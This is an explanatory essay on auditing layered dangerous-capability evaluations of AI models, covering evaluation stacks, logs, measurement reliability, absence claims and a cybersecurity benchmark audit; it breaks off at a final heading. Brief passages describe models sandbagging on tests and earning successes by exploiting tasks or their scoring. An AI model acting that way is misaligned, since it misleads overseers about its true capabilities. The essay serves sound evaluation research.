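# Auditing Layered AI Evaluations and Contesting Dangerous-Capability Claims

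## The parts of an AI capability test and what it means to contest its result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. Outside organisations also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Developers use the results to help decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. The public usually learns the results from a system card, a report released with a new model. Details of how the developer reached them can be scant, according to NPR.

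That outcome is usually only a percentage, or a sentence stating whether the model reaches some level of risk. The evaluation stack is everything that turns a model's behaviour into a reported result, from the task set to the final verdict. A layer is one part of the stack that someone can change while the other parts stay fixed. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) write a score as the output of nested stages, each working on the previous stage's output, so the number depends on both the model and the stages.

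### A network-intrusion test, layer by layer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a small company's network without human help. The test described below and its numbers are invented, but its parts are typical of real tests.

The developer's evaluation team starts with a task set of forty capture-the-flag challenges. In each one, the model has to find a secret string, called the flag, on a target machine. The flag is the reference answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute has used this format extensively, partly because a script can check for success. It also warns that performance varies greatly from one area of hacking to another, so forty challenges about web servers would provide little evidence of a model's skill at, for example, taking apart compiled software.

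The challenges run in a test environment. In this test, each challenge uses two containers, which are sealed compartments on a computer that behave like separate machines. The model's commands run in one, and the other serves as the victim's machine and holds the flag. Someone has to decide what software the victim's machine runs, how well patched it is, and whether either machine can reach the internet. The prompt gives the model its task and includes an assumption about the attacker. If the concern is an inexperienced criminal, the UK AI Security Institute suggests prompts that imitate such a person, perhaps copied from recorded sessions with real novices.

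A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer. The scaffold in our invented example offers a command line and Python, and it allows three submissions per run. The harness is the software that runs the whole evaluation, which includes loading tasks, calling the model, recording the runs and computing scores. Usage is unsettled, however, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for the scaffold. It also reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better on simulated networks when the scaffold condensed the earlier part of a long run and kept what mattered for the task.

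Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, larger budgets or fine-tuning (further training on similar tasks). The team spends two weeks on this, using ten practice challenges kept separate from the forty test challenges, because tuning on the test tasks would inflate the score. For each call to the model, the inference settings determine how randomly it chooses words, how many tokens (word fragments) it may use, and which checkpoint (saved version of the model's weights) runs. Evaluators may test several checkpoints under a single product name. The team allows two million tokens per run and makes five runs per challenge, two hundred in all. The token budget can affect the result substantially. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved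 performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

Next, a script extracts the answer. In the invented test, it reads only what the model submits, so a flag that appears only in the terminal does not count. The scoring script then compares the extracted string with the real flag. If the task had asked for a written attack plan, the team could not have scored it by comparing strings and would probably have used a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. The UK AI Security Institute gives its judge models marking guides written by domain experts and calibrates the judges against human experts' scores.

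Aggregation turns the 200 results into one number, which can be calculated in more than one way. The model succeeds in 48 of the 200 runs (24%) and solves 18 of the 40 challenges at least once (45%). The developer's threshold rule, set beforehand, uses the second figure. A model crosses the threshold if it solves at least half of the challenges at least once. This model falls short, and the system card states that it cannot carry out a network attack on its own.

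Berriche and colleagues specify the middle layers of such a stack using nine configuration fields: prompt template, chat formatting, decoding (how the model picks each word), maximum output length, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, the policy on which questions count in the denominator, and aggregation rule. They mostly study question-and-answer benchmarks. A hacking test with a live environment adds layers, and so does the step from a score to a claim about danger.

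### How Inspect represents the layers

One example of a modular stack is the open-source harness built by the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. *Inspect* defines an evaluation as a "task" with three components. A dataset supplies inputs and targets, a solver produces an answer with one model call or a full agent, and a scorer grades the answer. The documentation includes a capture-the-flag example similar to the invented one. The agent has a command line, Python, three attempts and a limit of thirty messages. Its environment is a container, which Inspect calls a "sandbox", and the scorer passes the run if the flag appears in the submitted answer. An evaluator can replace any one of these parts with a single line of code.

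Every run also produces a log, the run record, which stores the prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings and score. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* lists the record's fields, and the right-hand column below matches them to the layers.

| Layer | Who usually chooses it | What an Inspect log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and reference answers | Evaluation team, or authors of a public benchmark | Dataset name and location, task IDs, each input and target |
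| Test environment | Task authors | Sandbox type and configuration file, setup script |
| Prompt | Evaluation team | Message history of each run |
| Scaffold | Evaluation team, or maker of an off-the-shelf agent | Solver names and arguments, code version, package versions |
| Elicitation | Evaluation team, within the access the developer grants | The set-up for that run; earlier trials have their own logs, if anyone kept them |
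| Inference settings | Evaluation team, with the provider's defaults for the rest | Model name, generation settings, limits on tokens, messages, time and cost |
| Answer extraction | Author of the scoring script | The extracted answer, if the script saves it with the score |
| Scoring script or judge model | Author of the scoring script | Scorer names and arguments, models in grading roles, each score |
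| Aggregation | Evaluation team | Metrics, number of repeat runs, rule for combining them |
| Threshold rule | Developer's leadership, or a government body | No field of its own |

Two rows have little in them because the log has no dedicated place for the rule that turns a score into a verdict, and the only record of the search for a good set-up is a set of separate logs. Even the UK AI Security Institute's advance test plans cover the elicitation protocol but omit the final prompts and settings, which the team chooses only after it has the model.

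If a test's outputs are stored, an evaluator can re-score them without running the tested model again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that re-scores an existing log with a different scorer or judge model. When an evaluator changes something earlier, such as the prompt or the environment, the old outputs no longer apply and the model has to run again, which is called re-generation. Berriche and colleagues note that re-scoring isolates the effect of the changed part exactly, because the outputs stay fixed. In re-generation, the change affects the scores through new outputs. The Institute's *Log Files* explains that Inspect also lets a reviewer correct individual scores by hand, and that the log keeps the original value and records the reviewer's name and reason.

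A log of this kind still has gaps. By default, Inspect stores the raw requests to the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. According to UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, the built-in sandboxes drop the beginning of any command output above 10 megabytes without raising an error. The default container image carries a label that can point to different software after its publisher updates it. One of the built-in judge functions uses the tested model as its own judge unless the evaluator names another. These defaults are not hidden, and an evaluator can change all of them, but an outsider who receives a log needs to know which were in force. The evaluator also has to share the log, because Inspect writes it to a folder on the evaluator's own machine unless configured otherwise.

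### From a score to a safeguard

Large developers publish safety frameworks that tie test results to action. A typical one, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), starts from a threat model, which is an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It then derives a capability threshold from the threat model, describing in words what a model would have to be able to do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

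The 2025 text sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI builds or adopts tests that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it externally. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have protections in place during development, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves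 or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. A rating can also limit who gets access to a model. OpenAI released a model with a Critical rating only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The weak step in this chain is from the percentage to the wording of the threshold. The phrase "removes existing bottlenecks" doesn't imply a cutoff of 50% on forty challenges, so somebody has to choose one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. The biological threshold is even harder to translate into a score, because it concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, and an automated quiz doesn't test a novice. The UK AI Security Institute aims to attach a set of tests to each threshold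 and define in advance which results would count as above it. It also cautions against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

### Presence claims, absence claims and precautionary declarations

A presence claim is the claim that a model has a given dangerous capability. In principle, a single genuine success is enough to establish it, so the dispute is about whether the success was genuine. The training data may have included the task, or the model may have found a shortcut, such as a copy of the flag that the task author accidentally left in a folder.

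An absence claim states that a model lacks the capability or stays below a threshold, as the sentence in the invented system card does. Such a claim goes well beyond what was tested, since it covers prompts and budgets that nobody tried. OpenAI accepts that where performance is still improving with effort, a score is only a lower bound. An evaluator who wants to rank several models fairly will give them all the same scaffold, which may suit one of them badly. A reader who takes that model's low score for an absence claim has misread the test.

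The third kind is a precautionary declaration, in which a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made such a declaration for the Astra model on 7 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced it with a presence claim on 1 September. A precautionary declaration rests on doubt and a policy for handling it, so a critic cannot refute it by finding one inflated score. The critic would need enough evidence to remove the doubt, which amounts to proving an absence claim.

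### Reproducing, auditing and contesting

A second team reproduces the 45% by running the same scoring script on the stored outputs, which again gives 18 out of 40. The team then reads the records and finds that in six of the unsolved challenges the victim's web server never started, so no attacker could have found those flags. If the team drops the six, the score is 18 out of 34, or 53%, which is above the threshold. If it repairs the servers and reruns those challenges, the score could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, assuming the other 34 results stay the same. Anyone who repeats the original test with the original containers will get the same server failures, however careful they are.

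METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but that human reviewers then found some of the successes came from exploiting the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The second team's work on the servers was an audit. Auditability is how far someone outside the evaluating team can trace a result back through every layer and check it. Contestability is how far an outsider can mount a challenge that could change the accepted conclusion, which takes more than an audit finding. The developer might answer that the target machines were poorly defended, so even 60% would not demonstrate the capability the threshold describes, or that its leadership weighed other evidence. An outsider can also contest a result that contains no error. Suppose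 that in three more of the unsolved challenges, the model displayed the flag in its terminal but failed to submit it. Counting those three and leaving the dead servers in gives 21 out of 40, which is again over the line. Whether to count them depends on whether the claim is about breaking in or about submitting the flag.

A test can have one of these properties without the other. If a developer published every log but never wrote down its threshold rule, outsiders could check everything but overturn very little. Conversely, someone with only ordinary paid access to a model could disprove an absence claim by using the model to break into a well-defended test network, without seeing any layer of the developer's stack. Someone who doubts a presence claim cannot disprove it in a similar way, because failing to get a result out of a model is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

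Whether outsiders can challenge capability claims effectively therefore depends partly on whether layering hides errors or makes them easier to find. It can hide them because each layer passes on only its output. If a web server is down, for example, the scoring script registers a missing flag, just as it would if the model had failed. But separate, logged layers can also make errors easier to find. When the outputs are cleanly separated from the scoring script, an outsider can replace the script and see how the score changes, which nobody can do with an expert's overall impression.

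## What measurement theory says about scores built in layers

As a formula, the nested stages that Berriche and colleagues describe look like this for a model m:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the dataset, P turns each question in it into a prompt, I runs the model on the prompts, E extracts and grades the answers, and A combines the grades into one figure. The calculation runs from the innermost bracket outwards. The model runs only in step I, so anything a reader learns about it has passed through E and A.

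Two hypothetical models could both score 45% on a hundred questions, even though one knows 45 of the answers and writes them all in the expected format, while the other knows 90 but writes half of them in a format the extraction script can't read. A reader who sees only the 45% can't tell which model produced it. The reader also can't apply a standard correction for a bad layer, because the same layer can lower one model's score and leave another's unchanged. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the harness stopped every answer at the first line break, which wiped out the score of one model in ten because that model wrote its reasoning before answering.

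The number of possible pipelines also grows quickly with the number of configuration choices. If each of the nine configuration fields had two defensible options, a single dataset and a single model would allow 2 to the power of 9, or 512, pipelines, though this is a hypothetical total and not a count of pipelines people have run. The audit identifies only four choices for which a defensible alternative materially changes the measurement, and no more than three apply to any one benchmark. With two options each, that would leave at most eight pipelines, though a field such as maximum output length has far more than two settings. Across the eight benchmarks and nine fields, the documentation leaves 36 of the 72 settings unspecified and conflicts with the released code on another 8, so an outsider can't rely on the documentation for 61% of these settings.

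An auditor who changes one of the nine fields at a time needs only ten pipelines, including the original, but would miss any effect that appears only when two fields change together. There are 36 possible pairs of fields.

### Why re-scoring is exact and re-generation is not

Five of the nine fields, from the prompt template to the stop sequences, take effect before the model has finished writing. The other four, from the extraction rule to the aggregation rule, act on the finished text. The 512 scores therefore come from 32 sets of outputs, with 16 scores for each set. If both options for each of the four later fields work on stored text, an auditor with one complete set of stored outputs can work out 16 of the scores without running the model, but would need to run it for the other 496.

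Re-scoring the stored outputs Y compares A(E(Y)) with A(E′(Y)), where E′ is the changed script. Y is the same on both sides, so the difference has no margin of error, and the auditor can list every answer whose grade changed. The result is exact only for those outputs. The model in the invented hacking test displayed a flag three times without submitting it, but another model might never do that. The result is also exact only if the scorer gives the same text the same grade every time. A judge model may not, which is why Berriche and colleagues recommend fixing the judge, its prompt and its decoding settings.

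Re-generation replaces Y with new outputs, so the new prompt is only one of several things that could have moved the score. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so it would have produced different outputs even under the old prompt. If the model is hosted, the provider may have changed it between the two runs. The new outputs may also have a different style that the unchanged extraction script handles better or worse. If a team runs the invented test's 200 attempts twice with nothing changed and the success rate is 24%, randomness alone can easily make the two scores differ by up to about 8 percentage points. So a 5-point change in one repetition with a new prompt is weak evidence that the prompt matters.

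Neither method works when a fault is so deep in the original pipeline that nobody can remove it without changing something else. In those cases Berriche and colleagues fall back on what they call a peer gap, the difference between the affected model's score and the median score of the unaffected models. They rightly treat it as an estimate rather than a controlled comparison, because the affected model might have scored below its peers even without the fault.

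### How much of a ranking belongs to the model

Changing one layer shows how one test responds, but evaluators also need to know whether their result would have held with other tasks or another scaffold. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his co-authors set out in 1972 for behavioural measurements, addresses this by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to tests in which a model acts through a scaffold.

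They begin by fixing the object of measurement, which is the thing that a ranking is supposed to rank. It may be the model itself, or the model together with one particular scaffold. When the object is the model, and every model attempts t tasks through each of s scaffolds,

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

The capital letters are variances, which measure how widely something is spread:

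- M is the variance between models in their average performance over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested. This is the signal.
- T is the model-by-task variance. Some models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and a different choice of tasks would favour different models.
- S is the model-by-scaffold variance. Some models gain more than others from a given scaffold.
- R is the residual. It contains the luck of a single run and any effect peculiar to one combination of model, task and scaffold, which nobody can separate from luck without repeating runs.

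The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and their average scores over every such task and scaffold. The formula has no term for the general difficulty of the tasks or quality of the scaffolds, because a hard task or a poor scaffold that lowers every model's score equally does not change their ranking.

As the number of tasks grows, T/t and R/(t × s) approach zero but S/s doesn't change, so reliability rises towards a limit of M / (M + S/s). Adding tasks only measures the quirks of the same scaffolds more precisely.

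As an invented example, suppose M = 1, T = 1, S = 0.5 and R = 3.29. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the denominator is 1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033, or about 1.30, so reliability is about 0.77. The table gives some alternatives.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
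| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

Someone who can do 200 runs per model gains a good deal by doubling the number of scaffolds but almost nothing by doubling the number of tasks. With different variances, the advice could reverse. If T were 20 and S were 0.05, adding tasks would help more than adding scaffolds.

### What Hardy and colleagues found

The data cover 22 benchmarks, but the main results come from nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test results. These nine include 29,923 runs by 54 models through 13 scaffolds, counting one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The other 13 benchmarks each have too few tasks for separate estimates, so the researchers used them only in a pooled projection.

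On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs ranges from 0.935 to 0.994. In the same runs, the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranges from 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. Rankings of pairs are more reliable because variance from how well a scaffold suits a model counts as signal instead of error. The remaining error shrinks as tasks are added.

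Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. That gain would be on the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, where reliability would rise from 0.572 to 0.669. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, so adding more would raise reliability there only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two scaffolds agree on model rankings when both run the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability is 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks also helps when the aim is to rank models on varied work. The projection rises from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for all nine, and the pooled analysis of the other 13 benchmarks supports the same conclusion.

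Readers should know the assumptions behind these figures before using them to challenge a leaderboard. The method treats the scaffolds as a sample from a wider population, but each benchmark has only two or three, 11 of the 13 appear on only one benchmark each, and developers often build a scaffold together with the benchmark it serves. Estimates from so few scaffolds are imprecise. The 95% interval for the inter-scaffold figure of 0.151 is 0.004 to 0.577.

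Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they're all about equally good, M is small and the ranking is unreliable, even on an excellent benchmark. The same tasks might easily separate a more varied group of models. The calculation uses log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than percentages, and Hardy and colleagues ask readers to treat the numbers as approximate bounds on the stability of a published ranking. The limit formula still holds, because it is algebra, but 0.097 describes these scaffolds and models and shouldn't be quoted as a constant for AI tests in general.

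### From rankings to thresholds

A dangerous-capability verdict depends on whether a model's score reaches a threshold. In the invented test, the developer asks whether the model solves half of the challenges, regardless of how other models score. Task difficulty and scaffold quality therefore affect the verdict, even though they dropped out of the ranking formula. An easy task set raises every model's score and can move a model above the threshold.

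Hardy and colleagues give a second formula for this, called absolute reliability, that adds those shared effects to the error. Suppose the invented example has a variance of 4 in task difficulty, 0.5 between scaffolds, and 1 from scaffolds suiting particular tasks. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the ranking still has a reliability of 0.77, but absolute reliability is only 0.61. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.8 on the log-odds scale. For a score of 45%, one standard deviation each way runs from roughly 27% to 65%, which makes a cutoff at 50% close to meaningless. An error of that size wouldn't bring a model that scored 2% near the cutoff. A threshold verdict depends on the size of the error compared with the distance to the threshold, and a reliability coefficient doesn't measure that distance.

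On the real data, absolute reliability is lower than ranking reliability for all nine benchmarks, and for several it stays near zero no matter how many tasks the projection adds. The researchers conclude that these nine don't contain enough signal for reliable absolute scores. They calculate reliability on the raw-score scale and call the analysis illustrative. None of the nine is a dangerous-capability test, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to a developer's cyber or biology results. But it does mean that a developer who sets a threshold at some percentage has to show that the percentage is stable.

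Another mismatch is that generalizability theory averages over scaffolds as though someone picked one at random, while an attacker will try several and keep whichever works best. The claim that a model can't help anyone break into a network is therefore a claim about the best available stack, and an average over two or three stacks may be well below that stack's score.

### One success and ten failures

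One verified success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, but no finite number of failures proves it, because the claim covers every possible stack. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute build on this asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), arguing that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

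They cite GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, the model at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. With a new scaffold from a project named Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The 5% was therefore far below the model's limit. But the example is dramatic, and the first scaffold was evidently weak. We can't infer from this one case how often a low score stays low after a serious effort to raise it, and neither author estimates this.

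Failures do carry some information, and for a fixed stack it's possible to say how much. Let p be the model's true chance of success on one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave open at 95% confidence:

highest rate still possible = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% per run. That upper limit falls to about 3% if all of a hundred runs fail, and to about 1% if all of three hundred fail. In the invented test, the team made five runs at each challenge. For any challenge that went unsolved, those five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per run.

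If the true success rate is the highest the test leaves possible, the same equation gives an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who wants to rule out success by a determined attacker therefore has to make many more attempts than the attacker will, or find other evidence. Running the test ten times without a success is reassuring mostly if a real attacker would get only one try.

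Independence is also a strong condition, because a single fault, such as the victim's web server never starting, can make all ten runs fail. The bound covers only bad luck in repeated runs of the same stack. A new prompt or a larger token budget has its own value of p, and the ten failures provide no statistical guarantee about it. Running a poor scaffold ten thousand times gives a very tight bound on how well that scaffold works, but no bound on how well a better one would.

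### Could a lookup table pass the test?

Presence claims also have a weakness, because a positive result doesn't prove, by logic alone, that the capability extends beyond the questions in the test. A program could consist only of a table with the right answer to each question in the evaluation. It would get a perfect score and could do nothing else, but someone who saw only the questions and answers couldn't distinguish it from a capable model.

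The argument is sound, but it weakens some claims more than others. It doesn't affect the claim that the model broke into a particular machine on a particular date, because the break-in happened however the model managed it. The broader claim that the model can break into small companies' networks does depend on an assumption about machines that nobody tested.

Evaluators can check that assumption by writing new tasks after the developer has finished training the model, or by generating a new flag at the start of each run so that stored flags are useless. A live environment also makes a full table implausible, because the model has to react to what the target machine returns. With ten possible responses at each of twenty steps, the table would need an entry for each of 10^20 histories. The more realistic objection is that the model has memorised one solution, which needs only one entry. If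 a walkthrough for a public challenge was in the training data, the model may be able to repeat the commands without understanding them, and this will work as long as nobody has changed the machine. Evaluators can test for this directly by running the model on altered copies of the challenge.

Even pure memorisation can be dangerous. If a model has memorised a working attack on software that many companies haven't patched, a criminal can get that attack from the model. For this kind of harm, it hardly matters whether the model could have invented the attack. So the objection narrows many presence claims, but it overturns one only when the claim is about skill on new problems and all the evidence comes from old ones.

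Claims that a model lacks a capability face the opposite problem from the lookup table. The model may recognise a test and deliberately perform badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Fresh tasks don't solve this, because the model may recognise those as tests too. Barnett and Thiergart discuss one remedy, fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task so that it shows what it can do. They accept that this might work where people can supply training examples, such as known software flaws, but they don't think it works for skills that no human has, because there would be no examples to train on.

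### What an absence claim has to assume

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists conditions that must hold before a failed test can count as evidence that an existing model is safe. The list is explicitly incomplete and has three main entries.

The evaluators need to have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. Forty capture-the-flag challenges don't cover a criminal who uses the model to write convincing emails to get a password without attacking any software.

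The test tasks are valid proxies for an absence claim only if a model that fails them must also be unable to carry out the real attack. The attack must therefore be impossible without the skill being tested. Task authors naturally look for tasks where success would be alarming, which doesn't guarantee that the skill is necessary. The invented challenges would fail this condition if real networks had an easier way in than the one the author designed.

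Finally, the evaluators must have elicited the capability well enough, and the standard depends on who would cause the harm. For misuse by people, the evaluators have to do better than the attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify claiming this if its evaluators can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. The evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. For a model acting on its own, the evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify claiming that they have.

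To claim that its next model will also be safe, the developer must make seven more assumptions. Three extend the earlier ones to future threats and to precursor capabilities, the milder skills that developers watch for as warning signs. The other four are that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous skill, that the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall inside it, that the evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

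These arguments are logically hard to fault, but they're less convincing as a verdict on all absence claims. In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart write that failing to elicit a capability isn't strong evidence on its own that the model lacks it. That seems right for a single scaffold and a short effort, but failure after a more thorough effort is stronger evidence. If several competent teams with fine-tuning access and large budgets all fail, and the model also fails at much easier versions of the task, an evaluator has good reason to think that an amateur with a chat window will fail too. Evidence can therefore support an absence claim that specifies the attacker, the access and the budget. Barnett and Thiergart concede something close to this in principle for misuse, but judge that evaluations at the time of writing fell short of it. Evaluators can't establish the unqualified claim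 that no one could get the model to do the task by any means.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. The stopping rule is a large political demand, but publication would be useful without it. If a developer publishes its assumption that no attacker would use more than two million tokens on an attempt, an outsider can dispute that figure with a price list, without access to the model or any run records. A successful challenge would remove the developer's grounds for saying the model isn't dangerous, though it wouldn't show that the model is dangerous.

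## Experiments that change prompts, scaffolds or scoring scripts

Researchers can measure how much a layer affects scores by changing it and keeping the rest of the stack fixed. Berriche and colleagues did this for eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. They tested ten models: two commercial ones, four general-purpose ones with downloadable weights, and four that specialise in cybersecurity. They ran each model on each benchmark both with the benchmark's own prompts, settings and scripts and with a common harness that treats all eight benchmarks alike as far as the tasks allow. Some benchmark authors had released no script, so the audit team reconstructed one, and those "original" scores depend partly on the team's choices.

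The team checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of fault, which it calls failure modes. It found 34 faults across the 120 combinations of benchmark and failure mode, with at least two in every benchmark.

### How a line break cost one model 85.9 points

The fault that wiped out one model's score is in RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. It took several layers to produce it:

1. The harness sends the model a question together with a stop sequence, a string that makes the serving software end the output as soon as the model writes it. The stop sequence here is a line break, which suits a model that writes "B" and then starts a new line.
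2. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, begins by writing out its reasoning. This preamble contains a line break before any answer.
3. The serving software stops at the line break and returns an empty string.
4. The extraction script finds no letter in the empty string, and the scoring script marks the question wrong.
5. The same thing happens throughout the benchmark, and Qwen3.6 ends up with 0.0% in all five subject areas.

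To repair the evaluation, the team removed the stop sequence (a line break), raised the output limit from 100 tokens to 2,048, and cut the reasoning out of each response before extracting the answer. Qwen3.6 then scored 85.9% on average, ranging from 81.4% to 90.1% across the five areas. The team tested the higher limit and the removal of the stop sequence together, so the 85.9% average reflects the combined changes. Removing only the stop sequence might have helped much less, because 100 tokens is a tight limit for a model that reasons before answering.

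Re-scoring could not have recovered this score because the stored outputs were blank. Anyone with the run records would have noticed the thousands of blank answers within minutes, but a reader of the leaderboard would have seen only the 0.0%.

### Large effects and typical ones

The biggest numbers in the audit come from single models, so the table also gives medians. It covers eight of the 15 failure modes. A dash means the researchers give no median, usually because only one model was affected.

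| What went wrong or varied | Affected | Largest effect (points) | Median (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in the prompt | 4 of 10 models | 90.9 | 81.3 |
| Style of prompt (plain, with examples, step by step) | 10 of 10 models | 40 | 7 |
| Line break as stop sequence | 1 of 10 models | 85.9 | – |
| Sampling settings | 1 of 10 models | 40 | – |
| Rule for extracting the answer | 8 of 10 models | 79.7 | 1.3 |
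| Unreadable answers left out of the denominator | 3 benchmarks | 99.8 | – |
| Scoring by the probability of each option or by the written answer | 8 of 10 models | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Rule for crediting a named attacker, across two benchmarks | 10 of 10 models | 70 | 33.5 |

RedSage-Bench supplies three rules for extracting an answer but doesn't specify which one determines the score. Exact match accepts only the correct letter, while prefix match accepts any response that begins with it. On the same stored outputs, a small security model called Primus-Merged scores 0.3% by exact match and 80.0% by prefix match, because it often gives the correct letter and then keeps writing. Between these two rules, the scores of six of the ten models change by less than two points, while the other four change by 24.5, 43.5, 75.2 and 79.7 points. The median change of 1.3 points is therefore a poor guide to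 how much any particular model's score will change.

The sampling settings show a similar pattern. The audit used a human-checked set of 500 questions from CyberMetric, a benchmark of about 10,000. The CyberMetric paper specifies random sampling, but the released script leaves the settings at their defaults, which in effect always pick the most likely word. Eight models' scores differ by three points or less between the default and documented settings. Primus-Merged rises from 17.2% with the defaults to 57.2% with the documented settings, mainly because random sampling happened to make it write answers in the expected format more often. Its result changes on 274 questions, 237 from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong.

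CyberMetric's prompt also specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, usually copied the X. Foundation-Sec, one of the security models, returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers.

Gemma-4 also has the largest effect in the table. On a task that matches software flaws to their root causes, only two of its 1,000 answers were readable, and both were right. The benchmark's script drops unreadable answers before calculating accuracy, so it reported 100%. Accuracy over all 1,000 questions was 0.2%. When the team reran the model with the common harness, it scored 70.9%.

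### Changes in ranking

With the common harness, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks. On MMLU-CS, which has 100 questions on computer security, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 a complete reversal. On the other benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.73.

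These shifts in rank are less dramatic than they sound, because the common harness also pushed the models' scores closer together. CyberMetric scores originally ranged from 1.0% to 96.8%, but after the repair they ranged from 85.2% to 96.2%. With ten models within 11 points of each other, a few questions can move a model several places. The team redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and every shift of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. The team did not measure how much a model's scores vary between runs.

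Fixing faulty tasks can raise scores without changing the rankings much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re corrected faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a computer's command line. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings of 19 agents had a correlation of 0.958.

The common harness in the cybersecurity audit is not a neutral reference either, because it uses GPT-5.4, one of the ten ranked models, to extract and grade every answer. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regraded the stored answers of the other nine models, including GPT-5.4, on 22 of the 23 tasks and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results.

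The subject matter is a more serious limit. Four of the eight benchmarks, which hold nearly two-thirds of all the questions, consist almost entirely of recall questions. Much of the rest asks for analysis of written material, such as rating how severe a described flaw is. None of the tasks has a model interact with a live machine. The audit is therefore good evidence that these faults are common in published security benchmarks, but the effects may differ considerably in size in a capture-the-flag test. Berriche and colleagues expect that faults in stop sequences, extraction and denominators may occur in other fields, but say they did not test this.

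### When the scaffold makes the decisions

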